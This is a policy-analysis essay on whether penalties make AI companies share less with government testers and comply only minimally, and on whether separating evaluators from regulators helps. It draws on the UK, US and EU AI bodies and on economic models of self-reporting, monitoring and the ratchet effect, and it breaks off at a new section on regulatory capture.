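# Whether regulatory penalties reduce information sharing and push firms toward minimal compliance

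## The claim, the terms and the institutions

Overseeing advanced AI involves testing the models and examining how companies handle them. It also involves making binding rules and punishing companies that break them. Many people who design such oversight think one body should not do both jobs. They argue that a company that fears a fine will tell an inspector as little as it can and do only what the rule literally demands, but will speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish it.

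Governments have differed on whether to combine testing with enforcement. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) in 2023 as a tester with no regulatory powers. In the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that effective information sharing "requires a trusted actor with deep connections" across the field, and suggested that the institute could be one. The European Union gave both testing and enforcement to the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

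### Three claims in one

The argument for keeping the two jobs apart runs together three claims:

1. The disclosure claim: penalties reduce what firms share with the authorities.
2. The minimal-compliance claim: penalties lead firms to do what a rule literally requires and nothing beyond it.
3. The separation claim: putting evaluation in a different body from rule-making and enforcement cures both problems.

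One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company might report every fault promptly because it expects the authorities to find out anyway, yet spend nothing on safety beyond what the rule requires. Another might go well beyond the rule because its customers insist on it, yet have lawyers vet every message to the regulator. Penalties might also discourage companies from sharing information, as the disclosure claim predicts, even though separating testing from enforcement does not help. If the testers pass their findings to the enforcement staff, the company faces the same fine as it would without the separation.

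That last possibility is plausible. AISI's founding document lists regulators among those with whom the institute would share its findings, where appropriate. A company has reason to fear that its own disclosures will lead to a penalty, and creating a separate body does not by itself prevent that. A use limit would prevent it by legally barring the use of information that a firm shared for one purpose, such as safety, to punish that firm. Such a limit could be present or absent whether there is one body or two.

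The term "penalty" covers fines that can affect disclosure in opposite ways. A fine for having a dangerous fault gives a company a reason to keep quiet about it, while a fine for concealing the fault gives the company a reason to disclose it. Many regimes include both, so whether penalties reduce information sharing depends on which incentive is stronger. That depends a good deal on how likely the authority is to discover the fault on its own.

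### Terms

An evaluator is a body, with or without legal powers, that tests AI models or examines a company's safety practices and reports what it finds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined evaluations of AI systems as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties", such as whether a model makes it easier to mount a cyber attack, whether its safeguards hold against a determined user, and whether it can deceive the people operating it. AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

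Rule-making creates binding duties. For example, the EU AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Enforcement means checking whether a company has met its duties and imposing consequences if it has not, as when the Commission fines a company for supplying false documents. A regulator is a public body that makes rules, enforces them, or does both. An evaluator may find that a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, but only a regulator can order the company to keep that model off the market.

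Disclosure is voluntary when a company gives information or access without a legal duty to do so, and compelled when the law requires it. Giving AISI access to a model before release is voluntary, while reporting a serious incident to the EU AI Office is compelled. Such a report may also be self-reporting, in which a firm tells an authority about its own violation, accident or emission. Companies can still be under pressure when they decide whether to disclose voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A tester without legal powers to compel disclosure can therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to fines.

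Minimal compliance means doing only what a rule literally requires, even when more safety would take little extra effort. Suppose a rule obliges companies to test each model for help with biological weapons before public release. A company that complies minimally runs the tests once, on the version it is about to sell. It doesn't test the version its own staff have been using for months, although the tests are already written and would be easy to repeat. A company that goes beyond compliance also tests the internal version, and repeats the tests after every substantial update.

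Minimal compliance means doing exactly what a rule requires. It is legal, and it is an improvement if the company ran none of the required tests before the rule existed. The minimal-compliance claim is about the harm done when a rule displaces something better, for example when a company that used to search widely for dangers moves its staff onto the particular tests the rule lists.

### Why outsiders depend on the companies

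In most industries, an official tester can obtain the product. The US car-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can buy a car from a dealer and crash it into a wall. It analyses and publishes the results and sets national standards, so it is both an evaluator and a regulator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with AI, where testing has depended on what companies agree to share.

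The contrast is practical as well as legal. Outsiders cannot buy a model before its release, and some models are never sold. Even a released model gives an outside tester only part of what they need. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a filter may be blocking an answer the model could give. To find out, the tester needs a version without the filter, which only the company can supply. The company also holds the training records, the logs of what its AI agents did on internal systems, and its own list of incidents.

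In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still described safety claims as resting "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had picked. "Entirely" is too strong, because AISI also tests systems, although it can test only what a company chooses to give it.

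Both sides of the argument cite the government tester's dependence on companies' cooperation. If penalties make companies wary, a government that turns its tester into a regulator could lose the access its testing depends on. But a tester that relies on goodwill has no remedy if companies stop cooperating. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

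### Who holds which powers

The table sets out the position in late 2026 of three public bodies that test advanced models.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests models? | Yes | Yes | Yes; the Commission may also appoint outside experts |
| Writes binding rules? | No | No | Not alone; EU legislators passed the Act, and the Commission can amend some technical parts |
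| Can fine companies? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission, including to source code |
| Can keep a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

When AISI was founded, ministers said it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its position has changed little since. In November 2026, the Commons committee confirmed that AISI is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A 2026 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), written by a fellow whose post is named after Google, says the institute gets its access through agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

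This may change, because on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it much more widely in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. If ministers took such powers and had AISI do the testing, the institute would formally remain a separate body, but a company would have good reason to treat a visit from its staff as the first step towards a sanction.

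The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a division of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies share their models with it by agreement. The centre had no statute of its own when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. So a body that cannot fine the companies it tests may still have close ties to people with a great deal of power over those companies.

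The EU AI Office can draw on the Commission's legal powers. Under the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents do not show whether it has complied, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission can require access to the model for this evaluation, and can require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

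These fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to refusing access, supplying misleading information and breaking the Act's other duties. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. The company's choices should depend on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught and punished. If the company estimates a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected penalty is €30 million.

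The three bodies make a poor natural experiment for comparing Britain and the United States with the EU. Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office has both penalties behind it and a right of access, so either could explain a difference in what companies hand over. Telling their effects apart would require a body with a legal right of access but no power to punish, and the table contains none. AISI is not a clean example of separation either, because Britain has no regulator of frontier AI for it to be separate from. The United States has no national one, although several states have passed laws of their own. AISI's record can still provide evidence of how companies treat a tester when there is little enforcement anywhere in the background.

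### What would count as evidence

Testing the disclosure claim means comparing how much firms reveal with and without the prospect of a penalty, when the underlying danger is the same. The comparison must count both voluntary and compelled disclosure. A new law might well end some informal conversations with regulators and still leave the authorities knowing more, because companies must now file reports that they didn't write before.

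Testing the minimal-compliance claim requires measuring the performance of firms both above and below the legal standard. If firms that exceeded the standard drop towards it once enforcement begins, that supports the claim. If firms that fell short improve only enough to comply, the rule has achieved what it required. Measuring hazards the rule does not cover also helps, since neglect would show there first.

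Testing the claim that separation softens the effect of penalties requires comparing joined and separate bodies backed by similar penalties. Comparing a body that can fine with a system in which nobody can tests only the effect of penalties. Firms' belief in the separation also matters, because a company that expects its disclosures to leak between the bodies will behave as if they were joined.

Evidence of this quality is scarce, and the figures that are easiest to collect can mislead. The number of incident reports depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them firms notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year, notices half and reports 40% of what it notices. The authority receives 20 reports. If accidents fall to 60 and firms report 80% of what they notice, the authority receives 24. It also receives 24 if accidents rise to 120 and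 candour does not change. The industry could therefore have become safer and more candid, or more dangerous, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. Reports can also rise because a company installs better monitoring of its AI agents and notices more incidents, even if neither the number of incidents nor its candour has changed.

Inspection data have a different fault, which is that regulators tend to inspect the firms where they expect trouble. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 are careless and 800 are careful. Each year, 60% of the careless firms and 10% of the careful ones conceal an accident, whether or not they are inspected. The regulator can partly tell the two types apart, and inspects 100 careless firms and 40 careful ones. About 46% of the inspected firms then conceal an accident, compared with about 16% of the rest. This comparison would wrongly suggest that inspections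 cause firms to conceal accidents.

A comparison can also overstate the effect of enforcement. Regulators often inspect a firm after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better without the visit, so the inspection gets credit for the recovery. But firms that escaped inspection may change their behaviour after seeing a competitor fined. The uninspected group then no longer shows what firms do when left alone, and the comparison understates the effect of enforcement.

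Researchers have some ways around these problems. They can persuade a regulator to choose firms at random. They can also study a change in the law that applied to only some firms, and compare how the two groups changed. The best method is to check a firm's reports against a measure that doesn't depend on the firm, such as readings from a pollution monitor outside its fence.

Such methods are hard to apply to AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they face much the same laws at much the same time. Existing comparisons need cautious reading. Smith, for example, attributes delays in British access to new models to regulatory friction, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI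 law, so the threat of fines under such a law cannot explain the British delays, and some of the EU delays may have the same causes.

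## What economic models say a penalty does to disclosure and effort

Economists who model law enforcement usually assume that a company responds to the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. On that assumption, a fine discourages a company from sharing information only to the extent that sharing makes the fine more likely. That increase in likelihood depends on what the authorities could discover on their own and how the law lets them use what the company tells them.

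### A company deciding whether to share

In this hypothetical example, a company knows that its newest model has a fault that breaks a safety rule, and the fine is €10 million. If the company keeps its test results to itself, the regulator has a 10% chance of catching the company. If it shares them with a government tester, who passes findings on to the regulator, the chance rises to 40%. Outside testing is worth €2 million to the company because the testers know about dangers that its own staff do not.

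The company expects to pay €1 million in penalties if it stays silent and €4 million if it shares. Sharing therefore adds €3 million in expected penalties but brings in testing worth only €2 million, so the company stays silent. With a fine of €5 million, sharing would add only €1.5 million, and the company would share. It would share at any fine below about €6.7 million.

The decision to share also depends on how likely the regulator is to catch the company without its help. Suppose the fine stays at €10 million, but the regulator has good sources of its own and would catch the company 35% of the time anyway. Sharing then adds five percentage points to the chance of being caught and €0.5 million to the expected fine, so the company shares. A regulator that gets better at finding faults can therefore expect more voluntary disclosure without cutting fines.

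Cutting the fine also weakens the company's incentive to repair the fault. If the company repaired it, it could share its results without risking a fine and collect the €2 million benefit of testing. Under the €10 million fine, a repair turns an expected loss of €1 million into a gain of €2 million, so the company would spend up to €3 million on it. Under the €5 million fine, it would spend only up to €2 million. In this example, the larger fine leads to less disclosure but more repair.

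Three changes to the law would get the company to share without changing the €10 million fine for the fault. The first is a use limit, which bars the regulator from using the shared results against the company. The regulator's chance of catching the company then stays at 10% whether or not the company shares, so sharing gains the company €2 million. Sharing would still pay if the company thought the chance of the regulator breaking the limit was below two in three.

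A reduced penalty for self-reporting also works. If a company that reports the fault pays a fixed €2 million and the regulator closes the case, the payment cancels out the value of the testing and the company breaks even. This is better for the company than the expected €1 million loss from silence. Reporting would remain the better choice with any fixed payment below €3 million.

The law can also punish silence. Suppose a company that concealed a fault must pay €15 million on top of the ordinary €10 million fine. The regulator catches a silent company only one time in ten, so silence has an expected cost of €2.5 million. Sharing costs a net €2 million, so the company shares. The surcharge has to exceed €10 million because the chance of being caught is so low. If the regulator can see at once that no results have arrived, a flat fine of slightly more than €1 million for failing to file them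 is enough.

| Rule (€ million) | Result if silent | Result if it shares | Choice | Most it would spend on a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 | −1 | −2 | Silence | 3 |
| Fine of 5 | −0.5 | 0 | Sharing | 2 |
| Fine of 10 with a use limit | −1 | +1 | Sharing | 1 |
| Fine of 10, or 2 for self-reporting | −1 | 0 | Sharing | 2 |
| Fine of 10, plus 15 for concealment | −2.5 | −2 | Sharing | 4 |

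The last column shows that use limits give a company with a fault less reason to repair it than any other rule in the table, because the company gets the benefit of outside testing and still faces only a 10% chance of a fine. A government could make up for this by letting the testers' findings lead to a repair order with no fine.

### Reporting a known violation

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how an authority should set the reduced penalty. In their model, people choose whether to commit an act that benefits them and harms others. The authority examines each person with probability p and fines those it finds guilty an amount s, so a person commits the act if the benefit is at least the expected fine, ps. The authority then lets anyone who admits to the act pay a fixed sum r and escape examination. A guilty person accepts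 this offer if r is no more than ps.

If the authority sets r equal to ps, the act costs a guilty person the same on average as before, so the same people commit it. The authority saves money, though, because it no longer has to examine the people who confessed.

In an invented industry of 1,000 firms, 200 break a rule. The regulator inspects 10% of all firms at random and fines violators €10 million. On average it makes 100 inspections, catches 20 violators and collects €200 million. If it now offers to settle for €1 million with any firm that reports itself, all 200 violators report, and it again collects €200 million. It then inspects 10% of the other 800 firms, which takes 80 inspections instead of 100. The rule deters as many firms as before, and the regulator knows about 200 violations instead of 20.

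This result counts against the claim that penalties reduce disclosure, because none of the firms would pay anything to confess if there were no fine or no inspections. A risk-averse company has a further reason to report, since reporting replaces a one-in-ten chance of losing €10 million with a certain and much smaller bill.

Kaplow and Shavell also let the inspectors make mistakes. Mistakes weaken the deterrent, so the authority has to inspect more often to achieve the same effect, and the saving from self-reporting grows. Because every guilty party has already confessed, anyone the inspectors then punish is innocent. When the model includes several kinds of harm, the best policy is to examine people most often when they report nothing, and not at all when they admit to the gravest harm and pay the highest fixed sum. Under that policy, a regulator would not follow every confession with a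 long investigation.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI testing badly. It assumes that people know what they have done, but a company that gives a tester access to a new AI model may not know what the tester will find. It also assumes that confessing settles the matter. A real company might pay its reduced fine and then face lawsuits from customers or an investigation in another country, so the discount would have to be large enough to cover those risks too.

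### Looking for violations

A fine can make it cheaper for a company not to find out about violations, which it then cannot report. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) makes this argument about companies that the law holds responsible for their employees' crimes.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate it with a firm that has to decide whether to monitor its staff. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the government detects each offence with a probability of one in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. If the firm pays a fine F for each offence the government detects, its expected penalty is:

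- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring itself.

No fine, however large, will give this firm a reason to monitor, because monitoring raises the expected penalty in proportion to the fine. It adds €5 million when the fine is €10 million per offence and €50 million when the fine is €100 million.

Monitoring raises the chance of detection because it creates records that investigators can demand. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, where the US government drew evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's documents and recordings of traders' phone calls. An AI company deciding whether to monitor what its AI agents do on internal systems is in a similar position, because monitoring may prevent some harmful actions but also leaves a record of those it doesn't prevent.

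The result depends on the numbers. In another version of the example, monitoring cuts the offences from five to two and raises the probability of detection only to one in three. The expected penalty falls from F to two-thirds of F, which gives the firm some reason to monitor, but still too little. Suppose each offence does €1 million of harm and the fine is €3 million. Monitoring prevents €3 million of harm but saves the firm only €1 million in expected fines. The firm would therefore refuse to spend €2 million on monitoring, even though the harm prevented exceeds that cost.

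A fine of this kind can also reward a firm for announcing monitoring that it doesn't do. If the employees in the first example believe that the firm is watching them, three of them offend. The firm's expected penalty is then 3 × 1/5 × F, or 0.6F, if it is bluffing, and 1.5F if it is really watching. Employees who work this out will not believe the announcement, so it will not deter them.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the firm looked for offences. In the simplest version, a firm that monitored properly and reported what it found pays nothing. This gives the firm a strong reason to monitor, but it bears none of the cost of the offences that still happen. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a high fine for firms that failed to monitor and report, and a lower one for firms that did both.

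In the first example, each offence does €1 million of harm, and the formula sets the fine at €5 million for a firm that does not monitor and €2 million for one that does. Without monitoring, the firm commits five offences, each with a 1/5 chance of a fine, so its expected penalty is €5 million. With monitoring, it commits three, each with a 1/2 chance of a fine, so its expected penalty is €3 million. The firm will therefore spend up to €2 million on monitoring, which equals the harm from the two offences that monitoring prevents.

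Once the firm has found an offence, it will report it only if reporting costs less than staying silent. Reporting costs €2 million for certain. If the government has only a 20% chance of discovering the offence by itself, the €5 million fine for staying silent has an expected cost of €1 million, so the firm will say nothing. That fine would have to exceed €10 million before reporting became cheaper. Even a scheme designed to encourage reporting therefore needs a severe penalty for unreported offences, and the penalty must be more severe when the regulator is less likely to detect them itself.

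Arlen and Kraakman have less faith in use limits. They write that "it simply strains credulity" to suppose that firms would rely on one. Officials who had learned of an offence from the firm would have to ignore what they knew and build their case from other evidence. They would seldom succeed, so the fines in the few successful cases would have to be enormous, and some firms could not pay them. This criticism is weaker where the aim is to learn about dangers quickly and deterrence matters less, but a company's doubts about whether officials will ignore what it discloses are a problem for any use limit.

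Making the penalty depend on a duty to monitor has its own weakness, because a court has to decide how much monitoring was enough. That is fairly easy for a stockbroker's telephone recordings but would be much harder for AI agents, because companies are still inventing ways to monitor them.

A legal duty also covers only the conduct it specifies. Arlen and Kraakman note that a rule can ban particular bonus schemes that tempt staff to break the law, but it will miss pressures too diffuse to define. A fine for the harm itself gives the firm a reason to address all of these pressures, using its own knowledge of which precautions work. This works well for precautions that leave no incriminating record, such as tighter warehouse security or more careful hiring. On this account, penalties for breaching listed duties encourage minimal compliance more than penalties for harm do, because a company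 that has met every listed duty has no reason to do more unless it also pays for the harm it causes.

The argument about monitoring concerns the form penalties should take. Arlen (2022) still holds in *Countering Capture* that countries must make companies liable for misconduct if they want to deter it.

### Disclosure and real safety work

A company that discloses as little as it can may still work hard to prevent harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) treats disclosure and harm prevention as separate choices. In its model, an AI vendor decides how open its system will be to outside checks (t, for auditability) and how much work it will do to reduce harm (e, for mitigation). A business customer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it (m). The regulator penalises the vendor if the system causes harm and somebody has usable evidence.

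The main relationships are:

- Probability of harm: q = θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing.
- Probability of evidence: p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), which rises with the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring. The constants α and β set how strongly each one counts.
- Expected penalty: λF × q × (p + Δ), where λF is the scale of the penalty and Δ is the extra exposure that comes from independent auditors, whose access the vendor does not control.

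The vendor earns a fixed amount B if the customer buys. Its payoff is what it earns minus the expected penalty, the cost of openness t, and the cost of mitigation e. These costs are k<sub>t</sub>t²/2 and k<sub>e</sub>e²/2, so each additional unit of openness or mitigation costs more than the last. The customer buys only if t reaches a minimum, t̄, set by a procurement rule or a certificate.

It follows that the vendor stops disclosing at the floor. Anything more would cost money and make evidence likelier, and would win no additional sales. The amount of mitigation it chooses is

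e* = (λF / k<sub>e</sub>) × (H + Δ), up to a maximum of θ,

where H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm) / (1 + βm). H is the probability of evidence plus a small bonus: when there is less harm to find, the customer monitors less, and this also benefits the vendor.

The penalty scale, λF, multiplies everything else in that formula, so a larger penalty produces more mitigation. The vendor can reduce its expected penalty only by limiting the evidence or preventing the harm, and the floor stops it from limiting the evidence any further. A larger fine therefore makes prevention more valuable to the vendor, and no rule sets a level of mitigation at which it would naturally stop. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible standard exactly but mitigates less than would be best for society.

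In the numerical example, the initial probability of harm is 0.6, the disclosure floor is 0.2, and the other constants are 1. The best outcome for society is to remove the risk completely, which requires mitigation of 0.6. The switching cost measures how hard it is for the customer to change vendors. A customer who cannot leave gains little from discovering a problem and so monitors less.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Customer's monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
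|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, with audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Disclosure is 0.2 in every row, so someone who looked only at the vendor's paperwork could not tell the rows apart. In the third row, the audit alone removes the risk. An audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to do this at any switching cost, and the customer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

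The penalty is the same in every row of the table. In this model, doubling it and solving the same equations for the first row raises mitigation from 0.23 to 0.41 and lowers the probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.19, but the vendor's disclosure does not change.

It would be wrong to conclude that the penalty causes the secrecy. A small increase in disclosure above the floor changes the vendor's profit by

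−k<sub>t</sub>t − λF × q × α × exp(−αt − βm) / (1 + βm).

The first term is the cost of disclosing, and the second is the additional expected penalty. If the penalty is zero, the second term vanishes, but the first is still negative. The vendor would stop at the floor even without a regulator, because Burnat and Davidson assume that customers reward disclosure only up to that point.

Changing that assumption changes the result. Suppose customers pay the vendor 0.5 for each unit of disclosure, both below and above the floor, and are so locked in that they do no monitoring. There is no independent audit, and the other numbers stay the same. With no penalty, the vendor discloses 0.5 and does nothing to reduce harm. With the penalty used in the table, disclosure falls to the floor of 0.2, as the disclosure claim predicts, and mitigation rises to 0.18. With a penalty twice as large, the vendor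 removes the risk completely and discloses 0.5 again, because evidence cannot hurt it if its product does no harm.

Mitigation rises at each step, while disclosure falls and then recovers. The recovery depends on whether the vendor can afford to remove the risk. For dangers that AI companies do not yet know how to remove at any price, disclosure might never recover, and larger fines would keep increasing effort while reducing disclosure.

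Burnat and Davidson acknowledge other limits of the model. They chose its numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real companies. The model has one vendor that makes its choices once, so it leaves out reputation and the ratchet effect, which is a firm's incentive to hide what it can do because a regulator will base the next rule on it. They also warn that audits can become a formality. An auditor who depends on the vendor for access, or for permission to publish, adds little to Δ.

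### When a standard is too low

The vendor in that model faces no legal minimum for safety itself. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study such a minimum in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model to some level of safety. An adapter then turns it into a product for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer still. The two share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

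With an even split of the revenue and no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the adapter raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the adapter's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the current 0.5. The developer can stop spending on safety, knowing that the adapter must make up the difference. The adapter then provides all of the safety at a cost of 0.16 and receives 0.2 in revenue, so staying in business is still barely worthwhile. The developer also receives 0.2 but spends nothing, so it is better off than before, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

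With these numbers, a standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard will reduce safety for any split that gives both companies a share of the revenue. In their own example, the companies also renegotiate the split, and a standard of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

This is the harm that the minimal-compliance claim describes. It comes from a standard that is lower than existing practice and applies only to the adapter. The size of the penalty does not cause it, because penalties in the model are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule.

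A standard for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, both comply exactly. The finished product is twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. So minimal compliance with a demanding standard can be much better than what companies would do if left alone.

Both companies gain from this arrangement, but they can't rely on a voluntary agreement because the adapter moves last. Once the developer had reached 0.5, an adapter free to choose would stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer foresees this and does not make the investment. The law solves the problem by holding each company to its side of the bargain. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. They found the same two effects when they added performance as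 a second attribute and solved 49,686 variations of the game by computer.

The companies' gain depends on customers paying more for every increase in safety, without limit. If customers stopped paying more for safety beyond 0.5, each company would still spend 0.25 to meet the higher standards, but its share of the revenue would be only 0.25. Both would earn nothing, so they would not welcome the law and would be on the verge of leaving the market.

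## What economic models say about dividing the evaluator from the regulator

A promise to limit how officials use information, or to reduce a penalty, persuades a company to share only if the company believes that officials will keep the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. It is one theoretical reason to expect that a separate evaluator and regulator might learn more than a single body doing both jobs.

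### The promise problem

Suppose one agency both tests models and fines companies, and promises not to fine anyone for a fault that its testers find. A company trusts the promise and hands over a model, and the testers find a serious fault. The agency already has the model it made the promise to get, and a fine would bring in money, satisfy an angry public and warn other companies to take more care. The agency therefore has good reason to break its promise, and a company that expects this will not hand over its model.

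If the agency breaks its promise, companies will share less with it the next year. This restrains an agency that deals repeatedly with the same companies over small faults, but it matters less when the fault is grave or the official who made the promise has left. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) discusses a planner who sets production terms for a firm. The planner would do better by committing to future terms, but can change them at will, and a successor may not feel bound by them.

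Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, considers a government that cannot commit to blocking a merger. The government will allow the merger if it looks efficient at the time, and firms that expect this have less reason to innovate beforehand. The government can solve the problem by handing the decision to a competition agency whose staff have their own reasons to favour competition. An evaluator could play a similar part if its standing depends on companies continuing to send it models, because it would then have a stronger reason than a regulator to keep what it learns to itself.

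But the competition agency in Laffont's example makes the final decision on the merger, and an evaluator would need the same authority over who sees its findings. If the law requires the evaluator to pass everything to the regulator, separation doesn't protect the company. If the evaluator can choose, it will probably pass on the most serious findings, which are the ones the company fears most.

Separation would solve the promise problem in AI only if the evaluator could refuse requests from regulators, ministers and courts, and companies believed it would.

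### The ratchet effect

A company can also have reason to hide things from an agency that never punishes anyone. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. This practice creates the ratchet effect, in which a factory's managers have a reason to do less well this year because good results would bring a harder target next year.

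In an invented example, an AI company has safeguards that can block 80%, 95% or 99% of dangerous requests. Its customers like safer products, up to a point, so it earns €5 million a year at 80%, €6 million at 95% and only €3 million at 99%. Some other companies are less able and would go out of business if they had to block more than 80%. The regulator cannot tell the two kinds apart. In the first year there is no rule, and the regulator watches the companies. In the second year it sets each company the strictest rule it thinks the company can survive.

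If the able company blocks 95% in the first year, the regulator realises what the company can do and demands 99%. If the company blocks only 80%, the regulator mistakes it for a less able one and demands 80%. The company can then go up to 95% in the second year, since nobody will set another rule after that.

| First year | Profit (€ million) | Second-year rule | Profit (€ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
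| Blocks 95% | 6 | 99% | 3 | 9 |
| Blocks 80% | 5 | 80% | 6 | 11 |
| Blocks 95%, with a binding promise of no stricter rule | 6 | 95% | 6 | 12 |

The company gives up €1 million in the first year to save €3 million in the second. The example has no fine, but the rule still has to be enforced somehow, for instance by barring the company from selling a model that falls short. The last row shows the promise problem again. If the regulator could commit to stopping at 95%, the company would be better off and the public would get a safer product in the first year, but once the regulator has seen the company reach 95%, it would rather have 99%.

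In the model that Freixas and colleagues built, a planner pays a firm a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit it produces, then revises the terms after seeing the first year's output. The firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. An unproductive firm has nothing to hide, because the planner always sets terms that let it just break even. A productive firm compares two amounts:

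- Δ, the first-year profit it loses by producing as little as an unproductive firm would
- δG, the second-year profit it keeps by hiding, where δ is the weight it gives to next year's money.

G depends on what the planner believes. It is smaller (G₀) if the planner has learned nothing from the first year, and larger (G₁) if the planner is sure the firm is unproductive and so offers more generous terms. The productive firm always hides when Δ is no more than δG₀, and always reveals itself when Δ is at least δG₁. Between those two values, it hides some of the time.

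The planner can pay firms to reveal how productive they are. In the simpler versions of the model, a bigger first-year bonus makes hiding this more expensive. The planner can also offer terms so harsh that only a productive firm would operate, which reveals the firm's type but loses the output of unproductive firms. However, *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) finds that in a related model, no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself.

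Suppose a separate evaluator, which cannot punish the AI company and never recommends a penalty, runs the first-year test. If the regulator reads the evaluator's report before writing the second-year rule, every figure in the table stays the same, and the company still holds back. A limit on how the findings are used would not help if it only barred punishment, because a stricter rule for next year is not a punishment. The limit would also have to keep the findings out of rule-making, but informing rules is one of the main reasons for a government to test models.

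This would matter much for AI companies only if three conditions held. First, the rule-maker would have to base new rules on what individual companies show they can do. Second, a stricter rule would have to hurt the company that revealed its ability. That is doubtful if the same rule applies to everyone, since a leading company might welcome a standard that its rivals cannot meet. Third, companies would have to be able to hide what they can do without losing much. A company that sells its model on its abilities can hardly hide them from the public for long, but it could more easily hide how little a better safeguard would cost.

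The ratchet effect remains even when a company does not know how hard the next safety problem is. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* models a job whose difficulty neither the worker nor the employer knows. If the worker secretly slacks, the employer concludes that the job is hard, and the worker gets better terms in the future. An AI company that put little effort into a safeguard could benefit in the same way if the regulator concluded that nobody knew how to build a good one.

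### Whether two bodies are harder to capture

The officials in the models discussed so far are honest, but the best-known economic case for dividing regulators concerns officials whom the firm can win over with money or the prospect of a job.

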